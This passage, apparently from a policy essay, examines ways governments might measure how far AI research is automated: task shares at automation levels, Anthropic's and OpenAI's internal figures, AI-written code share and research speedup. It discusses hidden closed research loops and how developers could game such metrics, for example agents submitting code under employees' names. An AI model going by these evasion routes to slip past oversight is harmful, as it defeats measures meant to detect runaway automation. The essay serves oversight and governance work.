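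States must still be answerable for research projects, because a company can spread one across borders. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft would forbid each state to fund, host or supervise banned research, so none of the three could say that the project belonged to another. A threshold for automation could likewise measure each line of research and make every state involved responsible for reporting it.

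### If automated research stops looking like human research

Epoch AI cautions that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble current human research, so a list based on how people work could miss the activities that matter. For example, agents that can share their findings directly may never need to write a memo. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also expect tasks to change, with people perhaps spending more time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

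An outdated list of research activities could make a laboratory look less automated than it is. Suppose AI takes over every task that affects the next model, while people still write memos for the company's board. If the memos remain on the list, the automated share stays below 100 per cent, even though the research no longer depends on them.

Governments could instead define AI research by its outputs, counting anything that produces a better model. This covers unfamiliar methods, but nobody could tell from the model alone who or what improved it, since more chips or a larger human staff could have produced the same gain. The MIRI draft uses outputs more narrowly. It would restrict training runs above 10^22 operations to approved techniques. Inspectors who found a new technique in the training code would have evidence of restricted research, but they still wouldn't know whether a person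 or an AI system had done it.

One way to combine the two approaches is to start with what goes into the next model, such as its training code, data, practice environments and design, and trace who produced and chose each part. This boundary would include synthetic data and exclude billing pages, regardless of job titles. It would also work if the agents' methods were unrecognisable, as long as the developer kept records of where each part came from. But it would miss failed experiments, which show researchers which ideas to drop but put nothing into the finished model. Tracing also can't begin until the model exists, and by then a closed loop could have been running for months.

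## The share of research tasks done by AI

With an agreed list of research tasks, two governments could try to count how many of them AI does. Give each task i a weight w_i, for how much it matters, and an automation level a_i, for how far AI has taken it over. The task share at a chosen level k is

S(k) = (sum of w_i over tasks with a_i ≥ k) / (sum of w_i over all tasks)

and it runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The fraction is simple, but somebody has to choose the level, set the weights and rate every task. Any of these choices can move the result by tens of points while the laboratory carries on exactly as before.

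### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI published a rating scale along with its task list. Anthropic and others write the levels as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy for looking things up or polishing text, but people work as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
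| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks; a person directs it closely, makes the decisions and joins up the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task, with little or no human involvement |

If a training run crashes at night, an agent at level 2 suggests possible causes and an engineer investigates them. At level 3, the engineer tells the agent which logs to search and which repair to write. At level 4, she asks it to get the run going again, then checks and approves what it did. At level 5, the agent notices the crash, repairs the code and restarts the run while she sleeps.

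The distinction between levels 4 and 5 matters a great deal for a threshold at full automation. A laboratory where every task is at level 4 has a task share of 100 per cent at that level and zero at level 5. It isn't fully automated, because people still approve the work, so a threshold set at level 4 would include laboratories that people still supervise. But a threshold set at level 5 would exclude any task that somebody still approves, however little thought goes into the approval.

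Level 5 is also loosely worded. An engineer who checks an agent once a month has "little" involvement, but a suspicious government could dispute whether the same is true of one who checks every week. Anthropic's version of the level, as Mint describes it, is stricter. The system would have to find the problem, decide how to solve it, then develop, test and deploy the solution. An agent that carries out an assigned repair alone might reach level 5 under Epoch AI's wording but not under Anthropic's, because a person found the fault. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are "quite subjective" and gives examples of each level. Rival states would probably need to annex a long list of such examples to any agreement.

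### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applies this scale to the company's own research to produce a prototype R&D Automation Index. Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at "collaborates" or higher, and none of the areas Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

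The task share in August was above 90 per cent at level 3, 26 per cent at level 4 and zero at level 5. Two governments could therefore quote the index accurately and still disagree about whether Anthropic was almost entirely automated or not automated at all.

By subtraction, at least 64 per cent of the work was at level 3, which helps to explain how the share at level 4 could rise so fast. A task can improve a lot within level 3 without changing the level 4 share, then add its whole weight when it reaches level 4. If many tasks improve together, the share can stay near zero for a long time and then jump. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months may therefore exaggerate how much AI's contribution changed. The level 5 share could rise from zero just as abruptly, since it doesn't show how many tasks are close to that level. A rival would learn more from the share at every level than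 from a single figure.

According to Mint, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes it as a rating of different research tasks. Work records are a sensible source, but they don't cover all work equally. A debugging problem can fill a week of messages, while two senior researchers may drop a research direction over lunch and write down one line. Unless the company corrects for this, the weights will partly reflect what people write about. Checking the index would also require reading the company's internal conversations, and no government is likely to give a rival that access.

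Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Small errors matter because so much of the work is just below level 4. If 65 per cent of the work is really at level 3 and the model wrongly rates a tenth of it as level 4, the share at level 4 comes out 6.5 points too high. A newer model might also apply the levels differently, so that part of any change over time would come from the rater. Having people re-rate a random sample would help to find such errors, but both governments would have to trust those people.

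Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data and have them monitor measures like this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is only a partly encouraging precedent. Although Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the review, the evaluators could still publish their main conclusions. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure what to make of it, so giving a foreign inspector full access would not have settled the matter.

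### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released on 18 November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete a research task on their own. The rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

The results differ greatly by kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for three broad categories between August and October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds two narrower tasks to those in OpenAI's summary.

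| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| **Broad categories** | |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| **Narrower tasks** | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

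The two lowest rates are for practice environments and the software that runs models. A state might try to leave both out of its definition of AI research, which would make OpenAI look more automated.

These rates are not task shares, because they cover only the jobs researchers give to agents. If researchers gave agents half of the monitoring jobs and the agents finished 79 per cent of those, AI would be completing about 40 per cent of all monitoring jobs by itself. The rates also depend on which jobs people hand over. If agents succeed at 80 per cent of easy jobs and 20 per cent of hard ones, their overall rate is 50 per cent when half the jobs are easy and 65 per cent when three-quarters are, with no improvement in the model. The rate could also fall as models improve, because people would trust them with harder work. OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes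 in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026).

The choice of research ideas is harder to score. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI used Epoch's categories to sort its agents' activity between January and August, and that high-level planning remained rare. By November, the agents' role was less clear. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described working out ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. It is unclear whether the second case is level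 2 or level 3, and a rival's analysts would have less evidence to judge by.

### One laboratory, three answers

Even if everyone agreed on the ratings, the result could still depend on the weights. In a hypothetical laboratory that used to need 100 hours of human work a week, AI now leads the coding, running experiments and analysis. People now spend more time choosing experiments and making go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, because the agents give them far more results to consider.

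| Task | Human hours before AI | Human hours now | Does AI lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| Running experiments | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Analysis | 15 | 2 | Yes |
| Choosing experiments | 10 | 20 | No |
| Go/no-go decisions | 5 | 10 | No |
| Total | 100 | 40 | |

If every task has equal weight, AI leads three of the five, or 60 per cent. If tasks are weighted by the hours they used to take, its share is 85 per cent, because those three took 85 of the 100 hours. If tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them now, its share is 25 per cent, because people spend only 10 of their 40 hours on those three.

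Weighting tasks equally requires no time records and avoids assuming that a task matters more because it takes longer. The researchers Owen interviewed pointed out that planning is quick but vital. However, the result depends on how finely someone divides the list. If coding were split into four tasks, AI would lead six out of eight, or 75 per cent, but if choosing experiments were split into four instead, the share would drop to 37.5 per cent. Epoch AI deliberately divided work that calls for judgment more finely, so equal weights on its list would probably give a lower share.

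Weighting tasks by the hours people spent on them before AI was useful measures how much of that work has passed to AI. The weights stay fixed, so the share changes only when a task's level of automation changes, and shares from different years are comparable. But the developer needs good records from that period, and engineers were using coding assistants well before anyone thought of keeping such records. These weights also heavily favor coding, so the share gets close to its maximum while people still choose every experiment.

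Weights based on current hours describe the laboratory as it is today, and an inspector could check them against payroll and calendars. They also show where people are still needed, which is useful because, as Help Net Security notes, tasks that resist automation could come to constrain progress as they take up more of researchers' time. Their serious defect is that a task loses weight as AI gets better at it, because people spend less time on it. If people cut the time they spend on the first three tasks from ten hours to one and change nothing else, AI's share falls from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent, even though the laboratory has become more automated.

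Ideally, each weight would reflect how much a task contributes to progress. Setting such weights requires knowing which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion, which Epoch AI admits is tricky. Even correct weights might mislead, because research tasks depend on one another. If AI did the coding, running and analysis instantly, the 30 hours that people spend on choosing and deciding could still limit the pace. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude spends around 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input.

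With a threshold at 50 per cent, the invented laboratory is above it by the first two weightings and well below it by the third, current hours. A government will argue for current hours if it wants to protect its own developer, and for old hours if the laboratory belongs to a rival. A common rule has to apply to both countries, so the state with the more automated developers gains from current hours and the state that is behind gains from old ones. Either state can make its case without lying, because both weightings are reasonable ways to measure the share.

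The hours staff spent on each task before automation seem the best weights for an early-warning figure, because the share at least doesn't fall as automation deepens. The two governments could write one set of weights into an agreement and apply it to every developer, whatever hours its own staff once worked. This would be a counting rule, which fixes how to count something regardless of its true properties. A threshold of exactly 100 per cent would avoid the dispute over weights, since any set of positive weights gives that figure only when AI leads every task, but it would provide little early warning.

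### When the tasks themselves change

All of these calculations depend on the list of tasks staying the same. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AIs changes what work a company does. Suppose the invented laboratory's staff now also spend 15 hours a week checking the agents' output, a task that didn't exist before. Adding this task to the list lowers AI's share from 60 to 50 per cent with equal weights, and from 25 to 18 per cent with current hours. With old hours the share stays at 85 per cent, because the new task counts for zero hours.

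New tasks can also raise AI's share. Agents might start comparing thousands of small experiments every night, which no person had time to do. With equal weights, adding this task to the original five raises AI's share from 60 to 67 per cent, while both weightings by human hours give it no weight. If the agents instead combined running and analysis into one continuous process, the original list would shrink to four tasks and AI's share with equal weights would fall from 60 to 50 per cent, although AI would still be doing everything it did before.

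Statistical offices have a similar problem with consumer prices, because shops stop selling some products and start selling others. They periodically revise the basket and calculate the index both ways for an overlapping period to join the new series to the old one. States could revise a task list in the same way, perhaps once a year, but each revision would be a new negotiation, and both sides would know in advance which changes would raise or lower their own figures. I think the commenter's complaint is too strong only for one narrow purpose, because a fixed list does show whether people are leaving the work they used to do.

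### Closed loops behind an average

A company-wide average can also hide the automation that a threshold is meant to detect. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may remain slightly involved in most of a company's work while one line of research has already become a closed loop, in which AI leads every task.

Publishing a separate figure for each category of task might not reveal it. For example, two companies might each have ten equally large lines of research, with the same five tasks in every line.

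| Line of research | Tasks that AI leads at company A | Tasks that AI leads at company B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | Coding and running |
| 2 | Coding | Coding and analysis |
| 3 | Coding | Coding and choosing experiments |
| 4 | Coding | Coding and go/no-go decisions |
| 5 to 10 | Coding | Coding |

At both companies, AI leads all of the coding and 10 per cent of each of the other categories. With the categories weighted equally, the overall share is 28 per cent at both, close to the figure Anthropic reported for August, but only company A has a closed loop.

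Anthropic's statement that no measured area was fully autonomous concerns level 5, so it doesn't exclude a loop like company A's. At level 4, AI could lead every task in a line of research while a person supervised and approved the results. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic project that came close to this. Agents designed every experiment, and according to the company, setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". The project would count as a closed loop if the task list left out setting directions, but not otherwise.

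### Reporting by category

California may make companies publish some of this information. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the California Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting similar to what Anthropic now does voluntarily in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report to the governor dated 16 November 2026. They point out that Anthropic has published only aggregate shares. A law requiring only these would make the figures more regular but would not address the weighting problem or the hidden loops.

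Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the automation level for each category of task on a standard list. This would largely settle the dispute over how to weight the categories, because each government could apply its own weights. It would also show whether AI was moving from coding into choosing experiments, a shift that would barely change an average dominated by coding.

Reporting by category would still require averaging within each category. Monitoring and launching training runs are both part of running experiments, but OpenAI's agents complete 79 per cent of the monitoring jobs and 35 per cent of the launching jobs. The combined rate could be anywhere in between, depending on how many jobs of each kind there are. The categories might also leave out some important decisions. Epoch's list includes whether to commit a large amount of compute to a project, but Pistillo and colleagues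 note that it omits safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

To expose hidden loops, they propose a separate flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task. In the example, company A would have to raise the flag and company B would not. For a threshold between states, the flag is more useful than the average or the category levels because it doesn't depend on how tasks are weighted. It requires developers to keep records by line of research as well as by type of task. A developer could avoid the flag by having a person direct one task in each loop a little more closely, which would lower that task from level 4 to level 3.

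## The share of code written by AI

The share of a company's code that AI writes is much easier to calculate than a task share, because software teams already record every change to their code and nobody has to judge how independently an agent worked. Google has published its figure since 2024, and so far it has only gone up. These advantages explain why people so often cite code share as a sign of how close AI is to building itself.

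### The published figures

| Date | Company | AI's share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | 25% | New code |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Merged lines (outside estimate) |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged for production |
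| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | "Contributions" |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Merged code |

Google's figures cover the whole company, including a lot of software unrelated to AI research. All the figures come from American companies, and a threshold between states would also need figures from Chinese companies, calculated the same way.

Even figures for the same company may not be comparable. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90 per cent of the code there, then added that this applied to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average at around 50 per cent of merged lines, which are lines added to a code base that colleagues might use or the company might deploy. If all useful code counted, including scripts run only once, the share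 would probably be closer to 90 per cent. In May 2026 Anthropic measured Claude's share of merged lines at over 80 per cent, which would look like a fall if compared with Amodei's first statement taken at face value.

In a footnote to the May figure, Anthropic said its leaders had put the share at 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used "over 90" in its headline. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale later put the September figure at more than 90 per cent of contributions. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

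### Crediting a ten-line change

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program that loads training data. The agent suggests twelve lines. She keeps eight, five in the program and three in an automated test. She corrects a number in one of the five program lines, types two lines herself and deletes five old ones. The finished change adds ten lines, of which the agent's eight contain 240 characters and her two contain 160. AI's share of the change varies widely depending on how it is measured.

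| Counting rule | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| New lines, credited to whoever wrote them first | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| New lines, with the corrected line credited to the engineer | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| The same, without the test | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| New and deleted lines | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| Characters in the new lines | 240 of 400 | 60% |
| Suggested lines that the engineer accepted | 8 of 12 | 67% |
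| Whole change, credited to whoever wrote most of it | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Whole change, credited to AI only if nobody edited or added to it | 0 of 1 | 0% |

How edits are counted matters more as engineers spend less time typing and more time reviewing. If each corrected line counts as human work, AI's share falls when engineers review its code more carefully.

Counting deleted code can change the share just as much. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that he had added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000 in thirty days, all through Claude. The code base therefore grew by 2,000 lines. If a colleague had typed 2,000 lines and deleted none, Claude would have contributed 95 per cent of the lines the pair added, but 50 per cent of the net growth.

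Anthropic counts lines merged for production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers this conservative, because its system misses some of Claude's work and because ordinary software generates some of the other lines. The amount of code supports this. Between July and September 2026, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If Claude wrote exactly 90 per cent of that, the remaining tenth would still be more than 4.5 times an engineer's output in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review are surely not typing that much, so either Claude's share is nearer 98 per cent or much of the rest isn't handwritten.

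The production figure also leaves out scripts and experimental code. Leaving them out makes sense for a software company, but it is a serious gap in a measure of research, because a script that runs once may be an entire experiment.

### More code without more research

The same share of AI-written code can accompany very different gains in productivity. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 90 of them and she writes ten, AI's share is 90 per cent and she has saved most of her typing time. If she still writes her 100 lines and AI adds 900 lines of charts and convenience tools, its share is also 90 per cent, but she may have gained very little. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers at a company with a 90 per cent share would probably be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

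AI's share of code can also reach 100 per cent while people still decide what to build. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that AI was already writing all of some engineers' code in January 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*, by October Claude was writing all the code for Anthropic's platform engineering team, which had about 200 people that summer. The engineers still designed the systems and checked the results, and their managers remained cautious about letting agents change the code base directly. If the team also handed the design work over to Claude, AI's share of its code would still be 100 per cent.

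In the spring of 2026, Claude's research judgment was much less impressive than its share of the code. Anthropic took 127 moments from research sessions in which the researcher had made a strong next move, and had its models suggest a next move for each. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcomes of the sessions, preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The best model did better on 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, beating the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so they don't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers overall.

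Studies of software development also show that activity can grow much faster than finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests the developers wrote, which are proposed changes to a code base, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. Pull requests are also a measure of activity, since one may contain a new training method or just a corrected spelling mistake.

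Some of Anthropic's extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, and the fixes made a service more reliable without advancing research.

METR's estimate of how much progress in Anthropic's models has sped up is far smaller than the increase in code. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The periods differ from those for the code figures, and progress also depends on compute, but it would be hard to infer a near-doubling in the rate of progress from a 45-fold increase in code.

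### What eight times as much code might mean

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to convert code volume into a more useful measure, "researcher uplift", which is how many times faster researchers would have to do all their work to get the same benefit without AI. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025.

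Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces, O the amount of other work, and β the share of her time that she spent coding before AI. Kwa's basic model of her research output is

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

If C grows by a factor of M while O stays the same, her output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so β is 0.5. With M = 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

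In this model, extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa also considers a case where code is a poor substitute, because a researcher with more code soon needs more ideas and analysis. AI would then have to make her coding about 23 times faster for her to write eight times as much code, and she would spend 17 per cent of her time coding. Her uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, AI would have to make her coding only about five times faster, because she would move most of her time into it, and her uplift would be 2.91. The two uplifts are close because the same rise in code can come from a large speedup in coding of limited value or a smaller speedup in coding of greater value.

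Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. He also assumes that AI helps only with coding, so the true uplift could be higher.

The main objection is that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the connections between a project's tasks. His model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research, but they may spend time coding with AI because they enjoy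 it.

Kwa thinks these problems are unlikely to bring the uplift below 2, but some of his colleagues disagree. Two fairly modest corrections would bring it below 2. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after removing the excess is nearly worthless, useful code has grown only 2.7-fold and the basic formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

His method also works much less well with newer figures. He acknowledges that his estimates agree closely partly because of a mathematical coincidence, which occurs when code output has grown about 7.4-fold. The prospectus gives a 45-fold increase, though it may not count exactly the same thing. Putting that figure into his equations gives an uplift of 3.7 if code is a poor substitute for other work, 6.7 in the basic model and 12.2 if code is a good substitute. The lowest result would also require AI to make coding about 550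 times faster, which is hard to believe. The amount of code therefore becomes a worse guide to how much AI helps research as AI writes more code.

### Code share as a threshold

Governments could define the share of code written by AI precisely by agreeing on one counting rule, but developers could game that rule very easily. A developer could have AI agents submit code under employees' names, or keep the agents' work in scripts that never enter a shared code base.

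A rival government could not check the figure without access to a company's private code, which is among the company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that third parties had not independently verified several of its operating figures, according to Infobae. Anthropic currently has a commercial reason to publish a high number, because it sells the coding agent that produces the code, but a threat of sabotage would give it a reason to publish a low one.

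Code share also rises too early to serve as a threshold for full automation. It was above 90 per cent at Anthropic in September 2026, although by the company's own ratings Claude had led only 26 per cent of its AI research in August. A threshold at 50 or 75 per cent would be even less acceptable to Washington, since at least one leading American company has already passed both. Raising it to 99 per cent would not help much, because a company can reach that level by automating the writing of code without automating the rest of its research. Pistillo and colleagues consider measures of this kind already saturated or soon to be.

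Code share is still useful for developers whose share is not yet high. Redwood Research thinks that the share of merged lines has some predictive value and is easier to measure than a speedup. If the outside estimate for October 2025 is right, Anthropic's share rose from about half to over 90 per cent in eleven months. Another developer that reached half might therefore have less than a year before the figure stopped being informative, although one company is weak evidence. When a developer reaches half, its government could start asking for automation levels by category of task and for a list of any closed loops. It should not treat the 50 per cent figure as grounds for a threat, because an ordinary software company with good coding tools could reach it without doing any AI research.

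## Research speedup against a human-only baseline

Research speedup is the rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate that the same staff and compute would reach without it. If using AI lets a developer's researchers make a year's worth of progress in eight months, the speedup is 1.5. Governments that used this measure wouldn't need a list of tasks or a rule for crediting lines of code, and they would be measuring how fast the other side is moving, which is what a rival fears most. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a version of it in their safety policies.

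The speedup is hard to measure. A developer that uses AI everywhere can measure how fast its models are improving, but it can only estimate the human-only baseline, which is how fast they would improve without AI.

People also use "speedup" for quantities that are easier to measure. If an agent takes an hour to write a program that would have taken an engineer a day, coding has sped up, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do. Kwa's "researcher uplift" covers everything a researcher does, but a company whose researchers each get twice as much done may not progress twice as fast, because they share a limited supply of chips. A comparison with an earlier year also includes the effects of new staff and new data centres. One developer could truthfully report that it codes ten times as fast as it used to, its researchers are three times as productive, its models are improving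 twice as fast as in 2024, and its research speedup is 1.5.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Coding, running experiments and analysis take 85 of them, and choosing experiments and making go/no-go decisions take the other 15. If AI makes the coding, running and analysis ten times as fast, they take 8.5 hours. The other 15 hours stay as they were, so the project takes 23.5 hours and the team works about 4.3 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the overall speedup is

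S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.85 and s is 10. Even if AI did its share instantly, the 15 hours would remain, and S would be 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. Pistillo and colleagues apply it to AI research and conclude that each further step toward full automation brings a greater speedup than the last. With tools that work ten times as fast, raising p from 0.75 to 0.85 increases S from 3.1 to 4.3, and a further rise to 0.95 brings S to 6.9. From either starting point, a developer gains slightly more by extending its tenfold tools to another tenth of the work than by making them infinitely fast where it already uses them. This is bad news for a rival, because the speedup may rise most steeply just as the last human tasks disappear.

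The formula assumes that the human part of the work stays the same size. If agents produce so many results that people need 30 hours instead of 15 to choose and decide, S falls from 4.3 to 2.6. But researchers can rearrange their work to do more of the work that AI speeds up. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that if a team used to spend half its time on work other than coding, and code were useless without a matching amount of that other work, the team would have no reason to write more than twice as much code as before. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either the limit isn't that strict or much of the extra code does little for research. Another comment describes a case in between, where AI makes it cheaper and quicker to test product ideas but the proportion of good ones stays about the same.

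### When experiments need chips

Even a team that does all its own work four times as fast has to wait for its experiments to run. A simple model makes the rate of progress R depend equally on research labour, L, and on compute for research, C:

R = L^(1/2) × C^(1/2)

If AI makes labour 4.3 times as effective and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by the square root of 4.3, or about 2.1. Infinitely fast tools, which raised the labour figure to 6.7, would increase the speedup only to 2.6. In this model, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much effective labour, and the fivefold pace in OpenAI's policy takes 25 times as much.

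A speedup from more compute can also be mistaken for a speedup from AI. Suppose a developer is progressing twice as fast as it did two years ago and has three times the compute. The extra compute alone would have multiplied the pace by the square root of 3, or about 1.73. That leaves a factor of 2/1.73, or about 1.15, for AI and all other causes, including new staff.

Nobody knows the right exponents, and the result depends heavily on them. If the exponent is 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, AI and other causes contributed a factor of 1.44. With the exponents swapped, the factor is 0.93, which would mean that they slowed research down. Two governments using the same data about this developer could therefore disagree about whether AI had helped it.

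### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to estimate a human-only baseline is to have some people work without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on code bases they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, a speedup of about 0.84. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

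Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is poor evidence about AI research in late 2026. Its more lasting finding is that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

In a follow-up that METR began in August 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. By then, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, so its estimates of the speedup were probably too low.

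A frontier developer would find it harder still to run such a trial. Chan and colleagues suggest randomized comparisons as one way to track automation, but warn that these take much more effort than staff surveys. While competing with other developers, the company would have to make some of its best researchers work without AI, and some of them might no longer be good at it. Even a perfect trial would measure only how much faster people finish tasks, not whether the company had enough chips to test what they built.

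### Asking the staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a survey to support its view that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the survey's framing and answer options were poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate responses to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

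By October 2026, self-reported figures were far higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

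The number may be less absurd than it looks, though. If AI makes 79 per cent of the work 12 times as fast, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speedup of 3.6, and with compute fixed, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. But staff would have given the same answer if AI had made 50 per cent of their work 12 times as fast and they had forgotten about the rest. Progress would then have been less than 1.4 times as fast.

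### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The third way to estimate a speedup is to check whether models are improving faster than they used to. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with more access than any outside group had been given before. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, agent spending figures, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to its own list, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

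METR had not expected a large acceleration, because good ideas get harder to find and progress also depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to speed it up. After seeing the data, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

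The main public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's ratio of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) compares how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. The ratio depends heavily on models that nobody outside the company has used, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that, with only the released models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A foreign government would normally have evidence only from the released models.

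The ratio of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, so it must be adjusted for causes other than AI to give a research speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed around 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Taken at face value, these figures imply a research speedup of roughly 1.6. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. Other causes alone would have brought the pace to 1.18, and 1.9 is about 1.6 times that.

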